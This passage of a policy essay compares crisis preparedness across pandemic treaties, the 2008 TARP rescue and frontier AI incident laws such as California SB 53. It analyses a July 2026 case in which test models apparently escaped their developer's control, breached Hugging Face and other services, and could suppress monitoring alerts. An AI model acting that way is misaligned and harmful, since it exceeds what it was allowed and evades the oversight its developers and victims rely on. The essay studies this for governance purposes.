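Those talks produced the Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty that WHO's members adopted on 20 May 2025. It covers matters that the Regulations mostly omit, such as how countries share vaccines. But the negotiators postponed the hardest part, an annex on access to pathogens and the benefits that come from them. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) describes a system in which countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences and, in return, get fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments.

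The bargain responds to a real grievance. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO's laboratories because companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. A country has little to gain from reporting an outbreak early if it expects to face travel bans and to get no vaccines in return for its samples. If the annex works, it will give such a country a reason to share, which a reporting deadline cannot do.

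Negotiators missed their May 2026 target and now aim to finish by May 2027. According to a draft decision quoted by Third World Network, the agreement will not open for signature until governments have adopted the annex, so no country is yet bound by it. Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) reports that one of the agreement's original architects warned in September about further delay. COVID-19 created far more demand for change than SARS did, yet the main treaty it prompted is still unfinished nearly seven years after the first cases. When SARS arrived, specialists already had a workable draft.

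WHO has meanwhile continued to use the older procedures. In August 2026, its emergency committee held its second meeting on an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo caused by the less common Bundibugyo virus (WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026)). In late November WHO (2026) updated its recommendations, calling for better security and faster research.

*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that delegates still disagree about what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential. This is one of the open disputes over the annex, and it would be familiar to the people who revised the Regulations. The draft would define such a pathogen as one that could keep spreading among people and cause a pandemic emergency. Delegates have not settled how to assess that risk or whether to add a list.

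## The 2008 financial crisis and plans drafted before the crash

In April 2008, two US Treasury officials, Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel, finished a memo on how the government could rescue the country's banks. Treasury did not take the plan to Congress because its officials expected Congress to refuse. That September, the financial system came close to collapse, and Congress approved a $700 billion rescue about two weeks after Treasury asked for one.

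In Kingdon's terms, Treasury officials had prepared a solution before the policy window opened, as some writers on AI now advise governments to do. Their experience is a useful test of that advice because they had thought about the problem for months and still had to improvise much of the rescue.

### A memo with no prospect of a vote

When Henry Paulson became Treasury secretary in mid-2006, he told his staff to prepare for a financial shock. Swagel (2009), in *The Financial Crisis*, recalls that Paulson was thinking of 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and a large hedge fund collapsed. Staff considered terrorist attacks, blackouts, hedge fund losses, the failure of a major financial firm and a disorderly fall in the dollar. By early 2007 they knew that many risky mortgages were going bad, but they did not foresee how badly this would damage banks, which held complex securities built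 from those mortgages.

In March 2008 the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed over a weekend, and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had to finance its sale to a rival. Kashkari and Swagel then wrote the memo, known as "Break the Glass", drafting more than a dozen versions in talks with colleagues and the Federal Reserve. They had in mind a $500 billion fund and listed four ways to use it.

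| Option in the memo | How it was meant to help | What Treasury did with it in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Buy bad assets from banks | Banks get rid of securities nobody can value | Asked Congress for this in September, dropped it in November |
| Insure the assets | Banks keep them, but the government covers some losses | Used it for $306 billion of Citigroup's assets in November |
| Buy shares in banks | Banks get capital to absorb losses | Made it the main programme in October |
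| Refinance risky mortgages with a government guarantee | Fewer borrowers default, so the assets gain value | Did not spend the rescue money on it |

The two officials also warned that buying assets would not help homeowners by itself and might not get banks lending again, according to a note by the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin, who obtained the memo (reposted by the blogger alfredkewl, 2013).

In April the economy still seemed to be growing, and Swagel thought it unimaginable that Congress would approve such a fund. Jester, Nason and Norton, who worked on the rescue at Treasury, add in *Bank Capital, Phase 1* (2018) that officials feared a refusal might set off the panic they wanted to prevent. Paulson could ask only once he could say that collapse was near, and Swagel writes that by then "it could well be too late".

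### The three-page bill

The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, and the next day the Federal Reserve rescued the insurer AIG. Investors pulled about $200 billion out of money market funds, which many people had considered as safe as bank accounts. On the evening of 18 September, Paulson and Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, told congressional leaders they needed authority to act. Treasury sent Congress a bill two days later.

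The April memo was an internal comparison of four options. Treasury drafted this bill only after Lehman had failed, seeking the power to carry out one of those options with a larger sum. Some accounts merge the two documents. Bank Director's *Break the Glass*, for example, describes the memo as the basic structure of the eventual programme.

The U.S. Treasury's *Legislative Proposal for Treasury Authority to Purchase Mortgage-Related Assets* (2008) is three pages long. It would have let the secretary buy mortgage-related assets from American financial institutions on any terms he chose, and hold up to $700 billion of them at any one time. The power to buy would have expired after two years. Under section 8, no court or agency could have reviewed his decisions.

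That section caused an uproar, and Swagel concedes that sending such a bare text was a mistake. Congress added a special inspector general, an oversight panel and limits on executive pay, and it held back half the money. The House of Representatives still rejected the bill on 29 September, by 228 votes to 205. The S&P 500 share index fell 8.8 per cent that day. On 3 October the House passed an amended version by 263 to 171, and President George W. Bush signed it into law, creating the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP).

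### Why Treasury bought shares instead

Markets kept falling, and Treasury changed its plan within days. Buying bad assets required auctions, and banks held more than 20,000 different mortgage-backed securities, each with its own pool of loans. Officials expected to run the first small auction in December and then buy perhaps $5 billion to $10 billion of assets a month.

Buying shares in banks was quicker than buying their bad securities and did more per dollar. A bank needs capital to absorb losses on its loans. If it must hold $10 of capital for every $100 it lends, a dollar of new capital supports another $10 of lending, while a dollar spent on its bad securities at a fair price removes only a dollar's worth of them. Jester and colleagues put the actual amount of lending supported at $8 to $12.

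Treasury could make the change because Congress had passed a broader law than the three-page bill. The Congressional Research Service's *The Emergency Economic Stabilization Act and Recent Financial Turmoil* explains that the original proposal covered only mortgage-related assets and that the final law added a second definition of what Treasury could buy. Under the wording in the U.S. Code (2019), that definition covered "any other financial instrument" whose purchase the secretary judged necessary for financial stability, provided he consulted the chairman of the Federal Reserve first and notified Congress in writing.

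Swagel argues that the original bill would also have allowed share purchases, since shares in a mortgage lender are related to mortgages. This seems doubtful, because the bill covered only instruments issued by 17 September 2008, and the banks issued new shares to Treasury after that date. Without the second definition, Paulson might have had to return to Congress during the panic.

Staff wrote the terms between 9 and 13 October. Treasury could not legally force banks to take its money, so staff made the offer attractive, with non-voting shares and a 5 per cent dividend for the first five years. On 13 October Paulson presented the deal to the heads of nine large banks, and all nine accepted. The government also guaranteed new bank debt. Treasury eventually invested in 707 institutions. It had committed $250 billion to its bank programmes and by 2018 had received about $275 billion from them.

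### How much the memo helped

The memo gave officials a short list of options they had debated with the Federal Reserve. When the favoured option proved too slow, they already knew the case for buying shares. But they had no draft law, no auction design and no terms for a share purchase, and they had not tried to persuade the public.

In a comment printed with Swagel's paper, the economist Luigi Zingales asks what people would say about a hurricane plan that took two months to start working after the storm. He unfairly counts the three-page bill as Treasury's only product in the six months after Bear Stearns, overlooking the memo. But he is right that officials could have worked out the details over the summer without asking Congress for anything. They had some excuse, since the failing mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac took up much of their time in July and August.

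René Stulz, another economist, argues in the same discussion that regulators had ample warning from August 2007 onward and should have planned for the worst case. He notes that even in 2009 the United States had no procedure for winding up a failing investment bank.

It is also hard to say how much the share purchases achieved. Zingales points out that the guarantee on bank debt began at the same time and may be much of the reason markets calmed. The most detailed defences of the programme come from people who designed it, and Swagel admits that his account will look self-serving.

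### The forum that became a board

Governments had also prepared internationally. After the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and 1998 spread from Thailand to much of the region, the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G7, seven large rich economies, created the Financial Stability Forum in February 1999. It brought together finance ministries, central banks, regulators and bodies such as the International Monetary Fund to look for weaknesses in the financial system. It had a small secretariat in Basel and no power to make rules.

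The Forum did not prevent the crash. It could only recommend changes, and China, India and Brazil were not members. Its members also shared much of the thinking that had misled regulators. Swagel recalls that US Treasury officials regarded the new financial products as fundamentally good because they let firms spread risk, although nobody knew how the products would behave under stress. One of the Forum's first projects was a study of hedge funds, which had been blamed for the turmoil of 1998 but were not the main source of trouble ten years later.

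But the Forum was studying the crisis before Lehman failed. In April 2008, the month of the Treasury memo, it gave the G7 more than sixty recommendations on bank capital, supervision and disclosure. The leaders of the G20, which includes the large emerging economies, drew on this work when they met in Washington that November. At their London summit in April 2009, they turned the Forum into the Financial Stability Board, with a stronger mandate and all G20 countries as members.

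The G20 soon told the Board to propose measures for banks that were too big to fail, according to an article for the Federalist Society. Regulators now score the world's largest banks, and a bank that scores above a set threshold automatically faces closer supervision and must hold extra capital. This is a trigger in the full sense, although the Board cannot enforce it and relies on national regulators.

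The Forum probably saved months of negotiation, but it was not indispensable, because the G20 could have set up a new body. It still shows that a venue can be useful after it has failed to prevent a crisis. Its members had misjudged the danger, but they could keep using its secretariat, meetings and contacts once they recognized their mistake.

### Preparing treaties for an AI crisis

In their Chatham House paper, Wilkinson and colleagues use 2008 as a precedent alongside Chernobyl. They believe binding global rules on AI are out of reach for now. The United States sees no reason to restrain its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home. China will not let outsiders inspect its models and training methods. Smaller powers mostly want access to the technology, and governments have far less money and expertise than the companies they would regulate. Wilkinson and colleagues expect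 rapid progress only when a crisis makes inaction too damaging.

They therefore want governments to prepare for that moment:

- **Treaty modules.** Diplomats would draft short agreements that governments could adopt separately. A government might, for example, accept one on sharing information about incidents and refuse another on limiting training. The texts would include "red lines", or risks that governments had already agreed were unacceptable.
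- **Crisis mandates.** Most government AI safety and security institutes test models and give advice. They would get the money and formal authority to help run an emergency response, while governments would define in advance the conditions that trigger emergency powers, subject to democratic control.
- **Technical tools.** Companies and governments would develop ways to shut down a model, contain a failure or distribute a fix quickly.
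- **Back-channels.** Officials and experts in rival countries would establish contacts they could use during a crisis, including a crisis line between governments such as the United States and China.

Another of their cases is WannaCry, malicious software that locked more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day in May 2017 and demanded a ransom. It disrupted over a third of England's health service trusts. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks afterwards, but little changed internationally. Wilkinson and colleagues say this was because no institution had jurisdiction or a ready procedure. That fits the contrast with finance, but WannaCry was also a far smaller shock than the financial crisis, so governments had less reason to act.

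They oversimplify 2008 when they credit a quick diagnosis to experts' understanding of how financial trouble spread. Swagel describes officials who were surprised when Lehman's failure caused a run on money market funds and alarmed foreign investors. Financial officials had a common language and decades of data, but they were still learning how this crisis worked while they tried to stop it. Officials in an AI crisis would probably have even less knowledge to draw on.

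### Leicht's case against building early

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht is more pessimistic about advance work. He thinks creating international AI institutions before a crisis is close to impossible, and that much of the effort spent designing them is wasted.

Part of his argument is about incentives and resembles the Chatham House one. He adds that governments disagree about how much AI matters. When the Biden administration sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips, he expected those in the lower tiers to bargain hard for a higher one, but few did. He concludes that their diplomats had not understood what was at stake.

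Leicht also argues that governments will keep revising their view of AI while diplomats negotiate, and that each revision can undo earlier compromises. This happened with the European Union's AI Act, which began as a technical law about product safety. After chatbots made AI a political subject, more senior politicians took over and reopened agreements that their officials had already reached. Leicht expects a global treaty to meet the same problem several times.

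He expects international rules to come from hurried summits, each about a narrow problem that has just become urgent. Such summits can go badly, as he argues Versailles did in 1919, when leaders who wanted to punish Germany dismissed expert advice and produced a disastrous treaty. He prefers the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, which dealt with one danger from one country and won the support of the United States, China and Russia, although it did not last. To prepare, he wants experts to write narrow proposals that politicians can adopt in parts at a 2 a.m. meeting. He also wants officials in countries likely to mediate, such as Switzerland and Qatar, to learn about AI now.

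Leicht's point about timing is a strong objection to treaties that fix detailed rules, because such rules depend on what governments currently believe, but a weaker objection to creating venues where governments can meet. The Financial Stability Forum remained useful after its members changed their minds about finance, and the 1985 ozone convention let governments start meeting before they agreed on any cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. Leicht could answer that the Forum was created after a crisis, and that the United States and China are not equally committed to any AI venue.

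### The risks of waiting for a window

Plans prepared in advance may not fit the crisis that occurs. Paulson's staff had looked back to 1998, and his preferred remedy in 2008 proved too slow. In 2007, Treasury also developed a quick way to modify mortgages, on the theory that borrowers were defaulting because their interest rates had risen, but later data showed that rate increases were not the main cause. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation still built on the method in 2008. Planners can limit this risk by preparing several options and asking for authority broad enough to switch between them.

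Broad authority has its own dangers. The law that let Treasury buy bank shares also let it lend to carmakers, which few members of Congress had in mind when they voted. Six months after the law passed, the Congressional Oversight Panel (2009) was still asking what Treasury's strategy was. Emergency powers can also outlast the emergency. Days after the September 11 attacks, Congress authorised military force against those responsible. Two decades later, presidents were still relying on that authorisation, sometimes to justify force against groups that had not existed in 2001.

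Legislators can write in an expiry date, as they did for TARP, which ended Treasury's power to make new commitments in October 2010. Congress also took away other tools that officials had used in the crisis, barring the Federal Reserve from lending to single failing firms and Treasury from guaranteeing money market funds with its emergency reserve. It had to lift the second ban temporarily when COVID-19 hit markets in 2020. So a legislature that feels misled about emergency powers may leave officials with too few of them the next time. A narrower grant with a clear trigger and an expiry date is easier to defend, but its drafters have to guess more about the crisis.

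The best-organised interests may also get the policies they want after a crisis. Zingales notes that the financial industry spent $422 million on lobbying in 2008, and he complains that Swagel never mentions it. Swagel himself says that people in the markets repeatedly suggested buying bad assets. Homeowners did worse. The economist Alan Blinder observed that the law mentioned preventing foreclosures at least a dozen times, yet the Bush administration spent none of the money on doing so. AI companies would be in a similarly strong position after an accident, since they would hold most of the evidence and employ many of the experts.

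Publishing the plans early would help with this, because weaker groups could criticise them before the rush. Treasury had a reason to keep its memo secret, since news that officials were planning for a banking collapse might have caused one. People who draft AI treaties seldom have that reason for secrecy. But the companies could also read the drafts and lobby against them for years, so publication would not make the contest equal.

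The most serious objection follows from Mengesha's warning that early AI failures may do too much harm for institutions to learn from them. Millions of people lost their jobs and homes in the financial crisis, but governments survived it and could write better rules afterwards. They might not get that chance after an engineered pandemic or the permanent loss of control over a powerful AI system. Even in 2008, waiting made things worse. Swagel believes the way Paulson and Bernanke had to plead for the money helped frighten Americans into cutting their spending.

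Wilkinson and colleagues reply that they do not want a crisis and are only preparing for one. That answers the charge that they welcome disaster, but such preparation does not help if the first event is already fatal. Leicht's expectation of many small windows is more helpful here. The collapse of Bear Stearns was one such window, and it prompted the memo six months before Lehman failed. Governments could use minor AI incidents in the same way, if they complete the kind of detailed work that Treasury left unfinished.

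Waiting for a disaster makes most sense for measures that governments have tried and failed to pass, such as a binding global treaty, but little sense for measures that one government can adopt alone. California, for example, did not wait for a disaster before it passed a law in 2025 requiring frontier developers to report critical safety incidents.

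## Frontier AI incident laws and the first incident they met

California passed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, ten months before the first known case of an AI model breaking into another company's systems on its own. When the incident occurred, the state already had a reporting requirement, a deadline and an office to receive reports, and the law named almost exactly this kind of event. State officials nevertheless said that the incident fell below the reporting threshold.

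### From a veto to a reporting law

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, had proposed a stricter law, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a large model, keep the ability to shut it down, and let outside auditors check their work. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, which appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), he agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". But he wanted rules based on evidence about where the technology was going, and he appointed a group of experts to provide that evidence.

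The group published its final report in June 2025. It endorsed no particular bill but recommended an approach it called "trust, but verify". Senator Scott Wiener then expanded SB 53, which had previously dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. His office said in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that the bill's reporting duty would cover major cyberattacks and loss of control over a model.

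The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, applies to frontier developers, which it defines as those that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, including risk from models they use only inside the company. They must send the state confidential summaries of their internal-use risk assessments every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

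The summaries and the incident reports go to the California Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires. An early draft named the attorney general instead. The change makes sense for coordination because an emergency agency already has duty officers and contacts in other departments, though the office had much less experience with AI.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

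A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident", and the law recognises four:

- **Tampering with weights.** Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make it work), alters them or steals them, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
- **Catastrophe.** There is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- **Loss of control.** The developer loses control of a frontier model, "causing death or bodily injury".
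- **Deception.** A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

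The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to file a report. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The first report can be very short, with the date, why the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the model was in internal use. Large developers that fail to report face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek.

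California's 15-day limit starts at discovery, while the 24-hour limit in the International Health Regulations starts when officials finish their assessment. California's rule is stricter on paper, but the law does not specify whether a company has "discovered" an incident when an engineer first notices something odd or when managers realise what it means, and in 2026 those two moments were weeks apart.

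### What happened in July 2026, and who knew

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Most of the chronology comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The alert of 27 June comes from Sabin's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

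| Date in 2026 | What people saw and did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents communicating and going online without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI's on-call staff, who decide that the test can continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, fixes some weaknesses and then resumes testing |
| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face detects and contains an intrusion |
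| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion, having told law enforcement, but does not know whose model was responsible |
| 19 July | OpenAI's own monitoring flags unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects that activity to the intrusion at Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its involvement, having contacted Hugging Face |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research publish a separate investigation of the models' behaviour |

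The people who handled the 5 July incident did not know the significance of what colleagues had seen in May. As with the near miss before Three Mile Island, nobody passed on a clear warning. This happened within a single company, which makes it harder to believe that a warning would have reached a state agency.

Hugging Face spent several days investigating the attack before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it could say only that an autonomous AI system had carried it out. It had no established way to ask the frontier developers whether the system was theirs. SB 53 would not have helped, because it requires developers to tell the authorities but not the victim.

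Ordinary safety measures also hindered Hugging Face's response. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The staff switched to an open-weight model on their own machines, and now advise other companies to choose and test such a model before they need it. In its disclosure of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had brought Hugging Face into a programme that gives trusted defenders wider access to its models. Such an arrangement costs little and does not depend on predicting the attack, so it could easily have existed beforehand.

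In updates a week later, OpenAI said that its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, and that it was notifying the owners. It had hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during pre-release tests.

OpenAI has since changed its internal rules to require staff to pause any activity that sets off the most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, the default was to continue. The new rule is a trigger in the sense used here, and it acts much faster than any state law. A report due in 15 days can help regulators learn from an incident like this one, but it can't help anyone stop it. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before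 the models breached Hugging Face.

### Applying the law to the incident

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that, according to the state, the event did not meet the threshold. The law's wording makes the state's position easy to understand for three of the four categories.

SB 53 covers tampering with weights and loss of control only when they cause death or injury. Hugging Face found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no tampering with the public models on its platform. OpenAI had clearly lost control of its agents for a time, but nobody reported a death or an injury, so the incident did not qualify under either category.

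The incident comes close to the catastrophe category because the models carried out a cyberattack without human direction and evaded their developer's control, two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition. But that conduct counts only when accompanied by the deaths or damage the definition requires. According to Sabin, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. That is a serious breach for the company, but far short of a billion dollars in damage.

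Deception is the only category that requires no harm, and here the state's conclusion is open to argument. The models certainly got around OpenAI's controls, but it is less clear that they deceived OpenAI, since exploiting a weakness does not require lying to anyone. The break-in happened during an evaluation designed to measure hacking skill, not to see whether the models would escape, so a strict official could say that the exception for tests did not apply. The official could also point out that OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot", which suggests increased risk. But "materially increased catastrophic risk" is a vague standard, and a company deciding whether to report itself has a strong incentive to read it narrowly.

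### How the definition shrank

The gap was deliberate. The version of SB 53 that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered in July 2025 had a wider definition.

| Category | Draft of July 2025 | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with weights | Any unauthorised access, change or theft | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophe | More than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or over $1 billion |
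| Loss of control | Death, injury, or damage to money or property | Death or bodily injury only |
| Deception | Any deception to subvert controls, outside a test designed to elicit it | Must also show materially increased catastrophic risk |

OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face incident under the draft. Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines and hire forensic specialists, which looks like damage to property or loss of money, and the draft set no minimum amount.

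A second analysis titled *SB 53* (2025), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the changes that legislators had made by September "to address opposition concerns". Legislators limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Anthropic supported the bill. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, and the state Chamber of Commerce wanted amendments.

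Only the whistleblower chapter keeps some of the wider wording. It has its own definition of a critical safety incident, which includes tampering with weights if it causes property damage. The chapter protects employees whose job is to assess or manage such incidents. They can go to the attorney general if they reasonably believe the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. This is a useful second channel, but it depends on an employee seeing the danger and having the courage to report it.

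This complicates Mengesha's case that AI is hard to prepare for because its failure modes are uncertain. Californian legislators had foreseen the failure mode and written autonomous cyberattacks and loss of control into the law a year ahead, but they set the severity threshold too high to cover the first real example.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York nearly enacted a broader law. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have covered events that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, such as a model acting without a user's request or a critical failure of a developer's controls. That wording fits the Hugging Face incident well. But Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December only after legislative leaders agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. Illinois has also adopted a framework inspired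 by SB 53.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, a department of the European Commission. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets more precise deadlines.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable event | Four categories, three of which require actual harm | Close to California's | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law; the code also sets a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches |
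| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, and 5 for a cybersecurity breach |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Models in internal use | Included, if the event meets the definition; large developers also file confidential risk summaries | Similar to California's | The Act excludes models used only for research before release; the code covers a model's whole life |
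| Position in July 2026 | In force | Due to take effect in January 2027 | In force, but the Commission could not yet impose fines |

OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance research institute. EU law may not have required it to. The main model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they reach the market. However, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, was also involved. A company in that position might well decide that notifying the authorities was safer than arguing that it didn't have to.

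However lawyers settle this point, the European rules have the advantage that the code names cybersecurity breaches as a type of incident with its own five-day limit. A company can therefore classify a breach before anyone has counted the damage. But GovAI notes that the EU does not require an independent investigation, and developers do not have to share what they learn with the rest of the industry. As a result, the AI Office may know more about the incident than Californian officials do without this making anyone else safer.

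### Counting warnings as well as injuries

A law that waits for injuries will miss most of the useful warnings. Dangerous technologies usually produce many small failures for each large one, and the small ones often have the same causes. By California's standard the whole Hugging Face incident was a near miss. GovAI points out that the public learned about the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies their agents had breached. It makes seven recommendations:

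1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to whoever is responsible for it.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early and candid reports by piloting "safe harbor" arrangements, which limit the legal risk of reporting.
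7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

Several of these address problems that were visible in July. With better attribution, Hugging Face might not have spent days without knowing who had attacked it. OpenAI chose its own investigators and agreed the terms with them, and GovAI thinks the limited scope of such voluntary investigations left important questions unanswered.

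It is hard to define a near miss so that a company recognises one. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in late May and again on 27 June and judged them unimportant. A duty to report events that could foreseeably have caused serious harm would have changed nothing if the same people had applied it with the same judgment. One way round this is to make the trigger a government's own decision to take emergency measures, as Austria, Italy and Switzerland proposed for nuclear accidents in 1986.

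An equivalent for AI might be a developer's decision to open a security incident because of what its own model has done. OpenAI opened one on 5 July. Under a 15-day deadline, the report would have been due on 20 July, the day OpenAI realised that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Under New York's 72-hour deadline, it would have been due on 8 July, about three days before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. To prevent the breach, an official would still have had to read the report, understand it and ask the company to stop testing within those three days. This trigger would also give managers a reason not to open formal incidents. It would probably do more to create a record than to prevent the next breach.

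### The costs of wider reporting

The most obvious drawback of a near-miss rule is noise. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that, according to the state's lawsuit, company officials admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If other developers have similar figures, the rule might produce a few hundred reports a year. An office with a handful of technical staff could sort through that many, and false alarms are tolerable at that volume, as they are in disease reporting.

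The number would be far larger if the definition covered every case of a model cheating on a task. OpenAI says such cheating is common in past and current AI systems and mostly consists of simple shortcuts, like looking up an answer on a public website. Reports of trivial cases would make the serious ones hard to find. Regulators could limit the reporting duty to events in which a model leaves the environment it was given, obtains access it should not have, or interferes with monitoring, but each limit is a guess about what the next serious failure will look like.

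Legal exposure is a harder problem, as the lawsuit shows. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and sued on 16 November, calling the incident "entirely foreseeable" and alleging a violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law (*'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*, 2026). He also accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and wants it to give up any profits from the practices he objects to (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Bonta supports his case partly with OpenAI's voluntary disclosures, including its discovery that agents in internal use could suppress monitoring alerts.

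OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found, and that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with it. Lawyers at other companies will have noticed that a candid technical report can end up in a complaint. But the state also accuses OpenAI of saying too little. It alleges that the company answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted letters. And OpenAI could not stay silent in July, since Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was looking for the culprit. So the suit discourages disclosure less than it first seems, at least for incidents with an outside victim. Companies have more reason to keep quiet about failures that only they know of.

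SB 53 does little about this. It exempts incident reports from public-records requests but does not prevent the attorney general from using them in court. American aviation offers a model for GovAI's safe harbour. Since the 1970s pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and a pilot who reports within ten days usually avoids a penalty for an unintentional violation. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. A similar rule for AI could protect a developer that promptly reports a near miss, while leaving it liable when its model damages somebody else's property. Companies might report everything to protect themselves, which would bring back the problem of noise and is a good reason to run a trial first.

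Reporting an incident should not take much work. SB 53 applies only to companies that can afford enormous training runs, and its incident form requires four pieces of information. Investigating one takes much more. OpenAI brought in several outside organisations, paused some training and moved staff to security work, though it had no legal duty to do so. A smaller developer might struggle if the law required an independent inquiry into every near miss. GovAI would require one only for events that are serious enough, so someone would still have to decide which events qualify.

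### The evidence dilemma

The argument over definitions rests on an older one about whether to regulate before the evidence is in. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace with Scott Singer as lead writer, calls this the evidence dilemma. AI changes so quickly that governments may lock in ineffective policies if they act too early, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. California legislators already knew of the problem from the International AI Safety Report, which warned that a sudden leap in capabilities might even make it too late to act.

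*Trust but Verify* defends SB 53, which lets companies design their own safety practices, since they have most of the expertise, but makes them disclose what they do and why. Officials can check the claims and use what they learn to write better rules later. On this view, a light law is worth passing early even if its first version is weak. The 1985 ozone convention worked similarly.

The law's defenders know it unusually well, but they also have a stake in its reputation. One member of the writing group, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the governor's expert group and has since joined Anthropic. Another now works at the Office of Emergency Services.

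Their argument is good for frameworks, risk summaries and whistleblower protection, which operate whether or not anyone gets hurt, but much weaker for incident reports. Evidence is collected early to reveal a danger before it does great harm, and a reporting duty that usually begins with a death or an injury collects it afterwards. The most informative event so far, in July 2026, produced a great deal of public evidence, but that evidence came from Hugging Face's security team and OpenAI's own decision to publish.

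SB 53 also provides little checking of what companies report. After legislators dropped the audits, the law left the Office of Emergency Services to review whatever companies send it, with no express power to inspect developers or demand documents. California's attorney general used subpoenas and an old consumer-protection law to seek information about Hugging Face. Alabama's attorney general had also subpoenaed OpenAI in August. General laws like these apply even to failures nobody predicted, but they are used only after the damage is done, and they make the company an opponent.

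### Attempts to repair the law

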